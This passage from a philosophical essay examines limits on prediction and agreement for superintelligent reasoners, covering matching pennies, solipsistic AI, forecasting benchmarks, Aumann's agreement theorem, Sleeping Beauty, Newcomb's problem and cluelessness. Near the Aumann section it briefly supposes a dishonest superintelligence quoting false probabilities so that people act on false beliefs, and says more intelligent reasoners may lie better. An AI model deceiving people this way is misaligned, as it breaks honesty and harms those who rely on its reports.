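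An outside observer may still find the game quite regular. Foster and Young point out that if each player responds to how often the other has played heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach those of an equilibrium. Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* describes a more general process, in which all players act on the same public forecast and the joint frequencies of their actions approach a mixture of equilibria. This is consistent with the theorem, because a forecast of 50% can be right on average over a thousand days even if the player's choice was certain on each of them.

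### When only one side is superintelligent

The theorem applies to players of any intelligence, so two superintelligences with opposed interests and private preferences would face the same difficulty as two people. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the unpredictability of rational agents among the proven limits on induction. Here, though, the evidence is hard to learn from because the other player is responding to the learner.

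A superintelligence playing against people may avoid much of this problem. The theorem implies only that someone fails to predict, and that could be the human. People also aren't perfectly rational. For example, they tend to avoid long runs of the same choice, and in the 1950s engineers at Bell Labs built simple machines that won more than half of their games by exploiting such patterns. A superintelligence might also learn what people want from their messages and purchases, whereas the theorem assumes that players see only each other's moves.

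People could still defend themselves in some situations. In matching pennies with equal stakes, someone who chooses by tossing a coin will win half the games on average against any opponent who can't see or influence the coin. But this only works in contests of that kind. Many of the things people want to do, such as getting to work, would go badly if they chose at random.

### Can prediction replace interaction?

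Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, apply similar reasoning to AI in society. They call an AI system solipsistic if its developers train and test it as though the world will not react to it. Such a system can excel at every fixed task and still do harm once people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it.

Suppose a navigation app finds a side street that has always been empty and saves each driver 12 minutes. Every 100 cars the app sends there slow each of those drivers by one minute. The total time saved peaks at 600 cars, which save six minutes each, or 3,600 minutes. With 1,000 cars the total falls to 2,000 minutes, and with 1,200 it falls to zero. But the historical data come from an empty street, so they imply that sending more cars is always better. Beyond 600 cars, anything that looks like an improvement in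 those data makes the real result worse. Trivedi and colleagues call this property "self-undermining" and show that it arises if others react strongly enough and their reactions hurt the system.

One could object that a more intelligent app would predict the reaction and stop at 600. Trivedi and colleagues reply that such predictions face three obstacles:

- **Novelty.** Nobody has data on how society responds to a system that has never existed.
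- **Reflexivity.** People who expect a system to predict them may respond to the prediction.
- **Combinatorial explosion.** There are too many people, institutions and programs to model together. If each is modelling the others, the modeller has to stop somewhere and treat some of them as fixed.

They also point to financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, and to epidemics, where people change their behaviour when they hear the forecast.

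These are good reasons to expect surprises, but they don't prove that a superintelligence would predict badly. As in the bridge example, a correct forecast can exist even when people respond to it. Market history mostly shows traders competing against others of similar ability, so it is weak evidence about a much more capable trader. A system could also start with a small trial and learn from the reaction. Trivedi and colleagues describe the extreme case of a solipsistic superintelligence as one that can anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment, so its failure to anticipate that response is part of the description.

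Their other argument would hold even if prediction were perfect. If a superintelligence could predict every vote in an election, it would still be wrong to cancel the election and install the predicted winner, because people affected by a decision are entitled to contest it and to demand reasons. This seems right, but it limits what a superintelligence may legitimately do rather than what it can know. Trivedi and colleagues add a point that also concerns knowledge. People form many of their preferences through discussion and experience, and a system that takes part in these helps shape the preferences it is trying to predict.

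Genewein and colleagues reply that superintelligence would not, in principle, be solipsistic. (One of them, Joel Leibo, also co-wrote the paper they are answering.) Their ideal measure of intelligence, which AIXI maximises, averages performance over all computable tasks. These tasks include cooperating with others who adapt, so a system that responded badly to others would score lower. But they accept in a footnote that building a highly cooperative superintelligence would probably take training and tests that go beyond today's mostly static ones, and that avoiding a solipsistic one is an important practical problem.

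The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Genewein and colleagues describe a system that does well at every kind of interaction, while Trivedi and colleagues criticise methods that include very little interaction. The reply is a convincing answer to the claim that intelligence itself leads to solipsism. But it doesn't show that a system could learn to cooperate without interacting, and a system with a high average score could still fail at particular games, such as matching pennies against an equal.

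### Forecasting world events

Most people whose behaviour affects whether a forecast comes true never hear it, so one can also test directly how predictable society is. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is little room to improve on trained humans at some tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them, particularly when they work in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

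Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then occurs scores 0.3², or 0.09. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers also add the squared error on the chance that the event doesn't happen, which doubles these numbers.

People had more room to improve at forecasting than many had thought. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) recounts that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein considered long-range political forecasting impossible, because experts had done no better at it than newspaper readers. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 on the doubled scale after one year,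 compared with 0.37 for the others. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. The project's questions mostly had shorter horizons than the ones Kahneman and Klein had in mind, so it didn't refute them, but it showed that one group of experts' failure is weak evidence of a limit. The 2016 paper makes the same point about AI, arguing that prediction has limits but that humans are not necessarily close to them.

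ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so no model can have memorised them. The questions come from prediction markets and regularly updated data. In October 2025 superforecasters led with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. These scores correspond to assigning probabilities of about 72% and 68% to what actually happened. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute extrapolated that they would catch up in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. These results predate every model now at the frontier, so they can't show that people are still ahead.

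AI systems also compete with people in seasonal cups on the forecasting site Metaculus. A system from the start-up Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in the summer of 2025, and in September 2026 an AI system reportedly won one of the cups. A win is impressive, but someone would come first even if all entrants were equally skilled. Each cup also has few questions, and a single surprise can decide several of them. Finally, the cups compare AI systems mainly with individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is especially about trained teams.

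These results make their prediction more doubtful than it was in 2025, but don't refute it. A better test would compare AI systems with teams of superforecasters on several hundred geopolitical questions. Even then, people would have to agree on how large a lead counts as "meaningful".

### Predicting individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, produced much less accurate predictions. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables about each family, collected up to the child's ninth year. For half of the families, the teams also saw six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

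The measure of success, R², is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complex machine-learning methods did little better than a simple model with four variables.

These results could mean that chance plays a large part in people's lives. But the data may also have left out something important, such as a teacher's influence or events after the child turned nine. And with about six times as many variables as families to learn from, the teams would have had trouble finding even the patterns that were in the data. Chance would limit every reasoner, but better data could overcome the other two problems. We can't tell from the contest which explanations are correct, because all the teams had the same information.

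Forecasting tournaments have a similar problem. A forecaster's score shows that at least that much accuracy is possible, but not whether more is possible. Suppose public evidence supports an 80% chance for each of 100 events. Someone who always answers 80% can expect a Brier score of 0.16, and someone who always answers 70% can expect 0.17 (lower is better). The first forecaster has done as well as that evidence allows, yet the two scores are almost the same. Someone with other evidence might know exactly which 20 events won't happen and score zero.

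We also can't learn much from tournament scores about what happens when people act on the forecasts. A superintelligence with an excellent record would have a large audience, so its forecasts could change who wins an election or whether a bank fails.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Reasoners who can't predict each other can still exchange opinions. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

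Suppose someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it is a 3 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, while Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Both know these rules. The ticket is a 1.

1. Alice knows that the number is in 1–3, so she says "one third".
2. Bob knows that it is in 1–4. Alice would have said "one third" for 4–6 as well, so he learns nothing new and says "one half".
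3. Alice concludes that Bob has 1–4, which she already knew. She says "one third" again.
4. Bob now reasons that if Alice had 4–6, his answer would have told her that the ticket was a 4. She would have become certain, so she must have 1–3. He changes his answer to "one third".

They now agree, though neither told the other what they had seen. Bob learned something from hearing the same answer twice.

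Two reasoners can agree without having found the truth, or even having combined their evidence. If Alice sees how one fair coin landed and Bob sees how another landed, both will say there is a 50% chance that the coins match. They agree immediately, although they could be certain if they told each other what they saw.

### How long would agreement take?

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that reaching agreement takes impossibly long, which would explain why honest, rational people still disagree. He found the opposite. For two people with the same prior to have at least a 1 − δ chance of agreeing to within ε, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

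1 / (δε²)

For a 95% chance of agreeing to within ten percentage points, the number of messages is about 2,000, up to a constant factor. Each message needs only two bits. The number of messages does not depend on how much Alice and Bob know, so two superintelligences with vast evidence would need no more messages than two people.

The bound follows from how much the reasoners learn from each message. As long as there is a chance of at least δ that they disagree by more than ε, another message should make their estimates more informative. The average squared estimate measures this improvement. It rises by roughly δε² with each such message and cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most about 1/(δε²) of them.

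This bound applies to estimating a single quantity. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), the agents instead tell each other which action they expect to be best. They can exchange arbitrarily many bits before agreeing, even in games where a better method would need little communication.

Computation is a bigger obstacle to agreement than conversation. Perfect Bayesians would have to average over every possible state of the world. Aaronson describes a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate them so closely that nobody could tell them apart from the conversation. The time it takes doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the disagreement allowed. For agreement to within ten points, the exponent is about a million, so the procedure would take far more steps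 than the observable universe can have performed. Aaronson expects that better procedures exist, and nobody has shown that agreement requires this much work.

### Which premises does intelligence supply?

In an example from Aaronson, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If both satisfy the theorem's premises, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average. Real people almost never move that far. A superintelligence would find some of the premises easier to meet than others.

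Intelligence helps most with rationality, although no finite reasoner can do all the calculations of a perfect Bayesian. Each side also has to know that the other is rational, and know that the other knows this. Two digital systems could inspect each other's code, which people can't do with each other's brains. But they would have to be sure they were seeing the real code, and no general method can verify every property of every program. A person talking to a superintelligence would have even less evidence of its rationality.

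Whether reasoners are honest with each other depends on what they want. In matching pennies, neither player has any reason to announce their next move truthfully, however intelligent they are. A more intelligent reasoner may also be better at lying. Reasoners with shared goals, or with records that others can check, have better reasons to tell the truth and believe each other.

Aaronson considers the common prior the weakest premise. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson challenge people who think their priors differ to explain why. If Alice and Bob differ because they had different teachers, they may have shared a prior before meeting them, and should treat what they learned as evidence. If we go back far enough, only their genes differ, and it seems arbitrary to trust an opinion because of the genes one happened to get.

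Aaronson replies that the same reasoning would require people to share a prior with extraterrestrials, and even with beings governed by different laws of physics. Nothing in the physical world could then determine that prior. Mathematics doesn't seem to determine it either, since even a prior like Solomonoff's depends on the choice of programming language. He also doubts that Alice has to give Bob's prior as much weight as her own just because she can understand it. Cowen and Hanson's challenge is a good reason to examine one's starting assumptions, but it doesn't show that all rational reasoners must begin with the same ones.

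Copies of one superintelligence would meet the premises most easily, because they would start with the same prior, could have the same goals, and would know how the others reason. They could agree quickly even after years of separate experience. Two superintelligences from different developers might exchange all their evidence and still disagree, but they could at least work out which starting assumption was responsible, something people rarely manage.

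If an honest and well-informed superintelligence tells a person that a claim is 90% likely to be true, the person should probably move most of the way towards its estimate. A dishonest one might give the same figure to get them to act on a false belief, and the more intelligent it is, the harder it may be for them to tell that it is dishonest.

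## Philosophical questions that no observation settles

Two superintelligences with different priors may still agree on what would show that one of them is right. On some philosophical questions, though, reasoners can share all their evidence, make no logical mistakes and still disagree, because they differ over what it is rational to believe, choose or value. One such question concerns a single toss of a coin that everyone agrees is fair.

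### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) discusses a puzzle in which researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her briefly on Monday, then give her a drug that makes her forget waking. They also toss a fair coin, and wake her again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. Beauty knows the procedure, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. The puzzle is what probability she should then give to heads.

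One answer is 1/2, because that was her probability on Sunday and she has learned nothing new. She already knew that the researchers would wake her. The other answer is 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, Beauty would wake about 500 times after heads and about 1,000 times after tails, so a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

Elga argues for 1/3 without relying on these frequencies. When Beauty wakes, it is either Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails.

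1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would seem exactly alike to her, so she should consider them equally probable.
2. Suppose she learned instead that it is Monday. The researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin without changing anything for her, so she should give heads the 1/2 that any fair coin deserves before it is tossed.
3. By step 1, the two tails cases are equally probable. By step 2, so are the two Monday cases. All three therefore have a probability of 1/3, and the coin landed heads in only one of them.

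The philosopher David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty should keep her 1/2 for heads and give each of the two tails cases 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, Bayes' rule raises heads to 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. "Double halfers" avoid this odd result by keeping heads at 1/2, but they must give up the usual way of updating when someone learns what day it is.

| View | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
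|---|---|---|
| Thirders | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Thirders also have to accept the strange result that Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday while certain that she will give it 1/3 on Monday. She will not have forgotten anything or learned anything new about the world by then. Elga accepts this. He thinks her probability changes because she no longer knows what day it is, and the day is now relevant to how the coin landed.

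### What could decide between a half and a third?

Repeating the experiment would not settle the question, because both sides expect the same results: half of the tosses land heads, and a third of the awakenings follow heads. Betting does not settle it either. If Beauty can buy a ticket at every awakening that pays $1 for heads, she breaks even at a price of 33 cents, since she buys two losing tickets whenever the coin lands tails. If the researchers sell her only one ticket per experiment, she breaks even at 50 cents. Scoring her beliefs for accuracy gives the same two answers. The probability with the lowest squared error is 1/3 if we add up the errors from all awakenings, and 1/2 if we average them within each experiment.

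Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, argues that Beauty should maximise how fast her wealth grows rather than her expected winnings. If she has to divide all her money between heads and tails at even odds at every awakening, her wealth grows fastest in the long run when she puts a third on heads. But this calculation again includes a bet for every awakening, so a halfer can attribute the result to the bets rather than the coin.

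A proof could do more than an experiment if it showed that one side's principles contradict one another. Ackermans (2026) attempts this in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. Suppose that Beauty has a dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, knows that she is dreaming, and can reason as well as when she is awake. She learns nothing from the dream about the coin or the day, so she should give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out "heads and Tuesday". The other three remain equally probable, so her probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If this is right, Lewis's view conflicts with his own rules for updating. However, Ackermans allows that Lewis's followers could become double halfers, who accept different rules.

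The two sides may also be answering different questions. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, accepts that Beauty's evidence on Monday supports 1/3. But he argues that someone who will lose information should update in the way she expects to make her later beliefs most accurate, and that this rule gives 1/2. He suggests that this conflict may explain some of the long dispute. Ackermans replies that Schwarz's standard of accuracy has very counterintuitive consequences in other cases.

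A superintelligence could work out every consistent combination of principles and what each implies, and it might find contradictions that people have missed. If several combinations remained, it would need some further reason to prefer one. Nobody has proved that no such reason exists, so this is a conjectured limit in the first section's terms. A superintelligence might also face the puzzle in practice, because a program that someone may have reset to an earlier backup is in much the same position as Beauty.

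### Newcomb's problem

*Another Attempt to Put Sleeping Beauty to Rest* compares Beauty's puzzle with Newcomb's problem, in which people disagree about how to choose. A very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed one. You may take both, or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

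If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box can expect $990,000, and people who take both can expect $11,000. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the outcome, therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever is there.

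If we ran the game many times, the people who took one box would leave much richer. Causal theorists expect this and reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Both sides agree about what causes what and about what each choice predicts, so more evidence would not change either side's mind. Comparing the theories by their results wouldn't settle the dispute either, because the two sides disagree about which results to credit to a choice.

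### From facts to values

Hume described a similar gap in ethics in 1740, when he complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Suppose an engineer shows that a bridge will collapse if a hundred lorries cross it today. To conclude that someone ought to close the bridge, we also need a premise such as "people ought to prevent deaths". Better engineering makes the forecast more reliable but doesn't supply that premise.

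The gap between "is" and "ought" has to be stated carefully. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior pointed out that the factual claim "tea is popular" implies "tea is popular or everyone ought to sing", which contains an "ought". But the inference would still be valid if any other claim replaced "everyone ought to sing". Charles Pigden later proved that logic alone never takes us from purely factual premises to a conclusion whose "ought" can't be replaced in this way.

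This doesn't show there are no moral facts. "The glass contains water" doesn't follow by logic alone from "the glass contains H₂O", although both describe the same liquid. Some philosophers think goodness is likewise identical to some natural property, such as promoting wellbeing. But they have no agreed test for what goodness is, whereas chemists could test what water is made of. Even a superintelligence that began with no views about value would therefore need some starting point besides observations and logic.

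### Would ideal reasoners agree about values?

The philosopher Sharon Street uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for imagined people who start from very unusual values and reason without mistakes. Derek Parfit invented one who cares about his future pain like anyone else unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Another is a perfectly consistent Caligula whose main aim is to make others suffer. Street holds that a person's reasons always depend on what that person already values, so she accepts that these eccentrics, if they could exist, might have no reason to change.

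Street's best-known argument, from 2006, starts from the premise that natural selection strongly influenced what people value. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Street argues that, if they are correct, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection for survival and reproduction to have led people to the moral truth. David Enoch, a realist, replies that survival is usually good, so creatures that evolved to value it would tend to have true moral beliefs. This removes the coincidence only for someone who already trusts the moral belief that survival is good, so the reply is circular in the same way as using any method to justify itself. A superintelligence would get its values from training rather than evolution, but it could also ask why that process would have led it to the moral truth.

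Parfit, a realist, expected people to have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. If distorting influences include whatever makes Caligula disagree, ideal reasoners agree by definition. But if they include only things like illness, self-interest and haste, a consistent Caligula seems to meet Parfit's conditions and still disagree.

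Nobody has observed a perfectly consistent Caligula, and every real person like him may have been confused about something. Superintelligences could provide better evidence. If a hundred of them started with very different values and all reached the same moral view, moral realism would become more plausible, unless they had learned that view from the same texts. If they remained divided, realists could still say that most of the systems had distorted judgement, but realists would have to identify what had distorted it. Agreement about morality would not guarantee good behaviour, because a system might believe that cruelty is wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

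### Cluelessness

Someone who knows what is valuable still has to work out which acts promote it. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) examines the worry that we have no idea, because an act has consequences for as long as the future lasts. Helping an old lady across the road delays her, you and other people by a few seconds. These delays eventually affect which children people conceive and everything those children do.

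Such effects neither fade nor cancel out exactly. Suppose helping her has 10,000 independent unforeseen effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad. Their total will typically be about 80 units from zero, far more than the value of the help. The chance that helping turns out better than not helping is therefore close to 50%.

Greaves argues that this "simple" cluelessness is harmless for anyone who decides by expected value. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a future dictator, there is a matching story in which not helping her does, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. The two cancel out, leaving only the value of the help itself.

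This requires a principle that we should treat matching possibilities alike. As with the balls in Laplace's urn, it can give different answers depending on which possibilities we count. Greaves replies that an exact match between two stories is a clear case even if others are not. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is therefore worse than she believes.

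Complex cluelessness arises when there are substantial but asymmetric reasons on both sides of a choice. Evaluators rank mosquito-net charities highly based on how many children they save from malaria. But saving children may also change the size of the population, and this could matter more than the direct benefit. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and no obvious way to weigh them.

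Suppose that saving a child counts as +1, and that the effects through population count as +10 if they are good and −10 if they are bad. If the probability that they are good is p, the expected value is

1 + 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 9

This is positive if p is above 45%. If the evidence only narrows p to between 30% and 70%, the expected value could be anywhere from −3 to +5. An orthodox Bayesian would settle on one number, such as 50%, and buy the nets. Greaves explores the alternative that a rational person should keep the whole range, which leaves the decision open.

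Better forecasting could reduce this kind of cluelessness. Demographers can study how birth rates change when fewer children die, and a superintelligence might model economies and ecosystems much better than people. If it narrowed p to between 50% and 60%, the expected value would lie between +1 and +3, so buying nets would be right anywhere in that range. But p may also depend on whether creating happy people is good in itself, which is a question about value rather than about what will happen.

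### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that many consequences of our acts have also not occurred to us, or have occurred to us only in vague outline. He calls this unawareness. If such consequences could add anything from −5 to +5 to the value of the nets, the range of +1 to +3 widens to −4 to +8 and no longer settles the decision. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) proposes comparing acts under every plausible way of valuing the outcomes we can't describe precisely. If the order of the acts changes with the valuation, we should not rank them.

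DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, divides his argument into three premises about impartial choices, meaning choices that count the effects on everyone, however distant:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect this of either act.
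3. Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds. We can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

The third premise relies partly on cases in which people discovered that a good deed might do harm. In *AMA* (2026), an online question session, DiGiovanni gives the example of campaigns against eating beef, which may cause many more animals to suffer if people switch to smaller animals such as chickens. Another participant mentions alchemists looking for eternal life who found gunpowder. A third objects that recent discussions of how to do good have mostly refined familiar considerations instead of discovering new ones. DiGiovanni answers that people had often known of these considerations only vaguely and so had given them too little weight.

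In the same session he accepts that a reasoner with enough information and good enough models could escape cluelessness. He considers that standard very high, partly because accurate forecasts a few years ahead don't show that someone can forecast the far future. He says advanced AI might meet it, but might not if some facts are inaccessible or no single prior is justified.

A superintelligence would have much more imagination and computation than we do, so it could think of more possibilities. But however capable it was, it could not list them all, so its prior would have to give some weight to those it had left out. Whether that weight affects a particular decision depends on how much the unlisted possibilities could matter, and they rarely matter for a choice about tomorrow's dinner.

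### Replies to the unawareness argument

One reply is that unforeseen benefits and harms cancel out in expectation, as in Greaves's simple cases. DiGiovanni objects that each new consideration we discover should change our view of those we haven't discovered, so we have no reason to assume that the benefits and harms balance exactly. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show how far from balanced they are.

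The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) argues in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* that the evidence may support a precise probability even if nobody has a procedure for finding it. He also proposes that acts that do good in the short run are more likely than not to do good in the long run, and he finds it absurd to deny that starting a nuclear war is a bad bet. A commenter asked him to imagine someone who thinks it is a good bet because the survivors might build a more peaceful world. Chappell answered that no procedure could settle that dispute, or a dispute with someone who expects the future to be unlike the past. This is a fair reply to the demand for a proof, but it means that his confidence rests on a starting assumption, as every inductive inference does.

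Chappell also uses an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare against the first premise. You can't decide between a ticket for a holiday in the Alps and one for a holiday at the beach, and adding $20 to either wouldn't settle the choice. Each ticket is in a sealed bag, you don't know which is where, and one bag also contains $20. You should take the bag with the money, although you know that if you saw the tickets, you would have no preference. So an act can be the better choice even if we don't expect a better-informed version of ourselves to prefer it. But the example works because each ticket is equally likely to be in either bag, and the arguments about population have no such symmetry.

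A proposal by DiGiovanni and three colleagues keeps much of DiGiovanni's argument but still offers a way to choose between acts. As Impartial Partially (2026) explains in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, they suggested setting aside everyone for whom it is unclear which act is better, and comparing the acts for everyone else. The child who would sleep under the net clearly benefits, so there is a reason to buy it. This may be a sensible way to act, but it doesn't tell us whether buying the net makes the world better overall.

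### Could a greater mind find the answers?

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, is optimistic about what reason can achieve in principle. His scrutability thesis, set out in *Constructing the World* (2012), holds that an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from the truths of physics and conscious experience, its own place and time, and the fact that there is nothing more to the world. He supports the thesis with an imaginary device, the Cosmoscope, which stores these basic truths, does any calculation and can show its user any scene in history. Someone with a Cosmoscope could solve an old murder or find out what water is made of. Since the device contains only the basic truths, Chalmers concludes that reasoning from them is enough.

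If he is right, pure reason could reach every truth about Beauty and about morality. But solving murders is weak evidence for this, because everyone agrees on what would count as solving one. Some moral realists think that two people could know all the basic truths, reason perfectly and still disagree about what is wrong, and nothing the Cosmoscope shows would refute that view. The thesis also implies little about a superintelligence, which could neither collect all the basic truths nor, by Gödel's theorem, prove every truth of arithmetic from one consistent list of axioms.

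Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that human minds can't answer some questions. He holds that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness. In his view, we can't find that property by introspection, which gives us access to consciousness but not to the brain. We can perceive the brain, but only its spatial features, and inference from what we perceive yields only concepts of the same general sort. He concludes that people can't form the concept that would explain how the brain produces consciousness, although another kind of mind might.

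The linguist Noam Chomsky argues similarly from biology that the inborn abilities that let a creature learn some things easily also put others out of its reach. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Because humans are animals too, Chomsky expects them to face "mysteries" they can't solve as well as "problems" they can.

McGinn's premise about inference is doubtful, since physicists have formed concepts such as quantum spin that resemble nothing we perceive. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals because a rat can't understand a question about prime numbers, while people understand the questions supposedly closed to them. That difference is real, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee understanding the answer. If some questions are closed to humans for McGinn's reasons, a superintelligence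 with other ways of forming concepts might answer them but be unable to explain the answers to us.

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any explanation could be beyond us in this way. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Deutsch regards creating explanations as a form of computation that humans can already perform without limit, and so calls them "universal explainers". On his view, people who fail to understand an explanation lack time, memory or interest, and computers can make up for a lack of time or memory. A superintelligence would therefore differ from us only in speed and memory. He adds that believing in something humans could never explain amounts to believing in the supernatural.

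But someone could carry out a superintelligence's program with pencil and paper, and eventually write down its conclusions, without understanding them. Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument that human understanding is universal. The appeal to the supernatural doesn't provide one, because something that only a better mind could explain would still be natural. Even if he is right, a difference in speed and memory could be decisive in practice, because no unaided human could finish an explanation that takes 10,000 years to read.

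### Does disagreement among philosophers show a limit?

In his 2015 essay "Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?", Chalmers accepts that philosophy makes progress, but argues that philosophers have not converged on the truth about its big questions. His main evidence is a 2009 survey of professional philosophers that he ran with David Bourget, in which 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 28% leaned the other way. In their 2020 survey, 39% favoured taking both of Newcomb's boxes and 31% favoured taking one. On Sleeping Beauty, 28% favoured 1/3 and 19% favoured 1/2. Many of the others were undecided. By contrast, mathematicians agree on the answers to many of the 23 problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900.

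Chalmers discusses several explanations, which have different implications for a superintelligence:

| Explanation | What a superintelligence could change |
|---|---|
| Questions leave philosophy once people can answer them, as happened with physics and psychology | It could answer more of them, but the ones still called philosophy would look as unsolved as before |
| The two sides use a word differently | It could separate the meanings and end the dispute |
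| Philosophers follow their teachers, fashions and temperaments | It could avoid these influences, though it might have others |
| Human minds are badly suited to the questions | It might be better suited |
| There is no fact to discover | It could at most show this |
| Opponents can always reject a premise | It could show what each rejection costs |

We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because most of them predict lasting disagreement. A long failure to agree is weak evidence that a question can't be answered, just as other long failures are weak evidence that a problem can't be solved. Fermat's Last Theorem, stated around 1637, went unproved until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and people would have been wrong to conclude from the long wait that it was unprovable.

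The last explanation, which Chalmers emphasises, is the best reason to suspect a structural limit. A valid argument shows only that we must accept its conclusion or reject one of its premises. Rejecting an axiom in mathematics usually means giving up a great deal that everyone accepts, but in philosophy we can often reject a premise and give up little else. For example, a halfer can reject one of Elga's steps without changing any other belief about coins. This freedom comes from how arguments work, not from human weakness, so superintelligences would have it too. They might use it less if they found arguments showing that rejecting a premise would mean giving up much more.

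People would find it harder to check a superintelligence's philosophy than its mathematics. A program such as Lean could confirm that 1/3 follows from Elga's premises, but not that Beauty should accept them.
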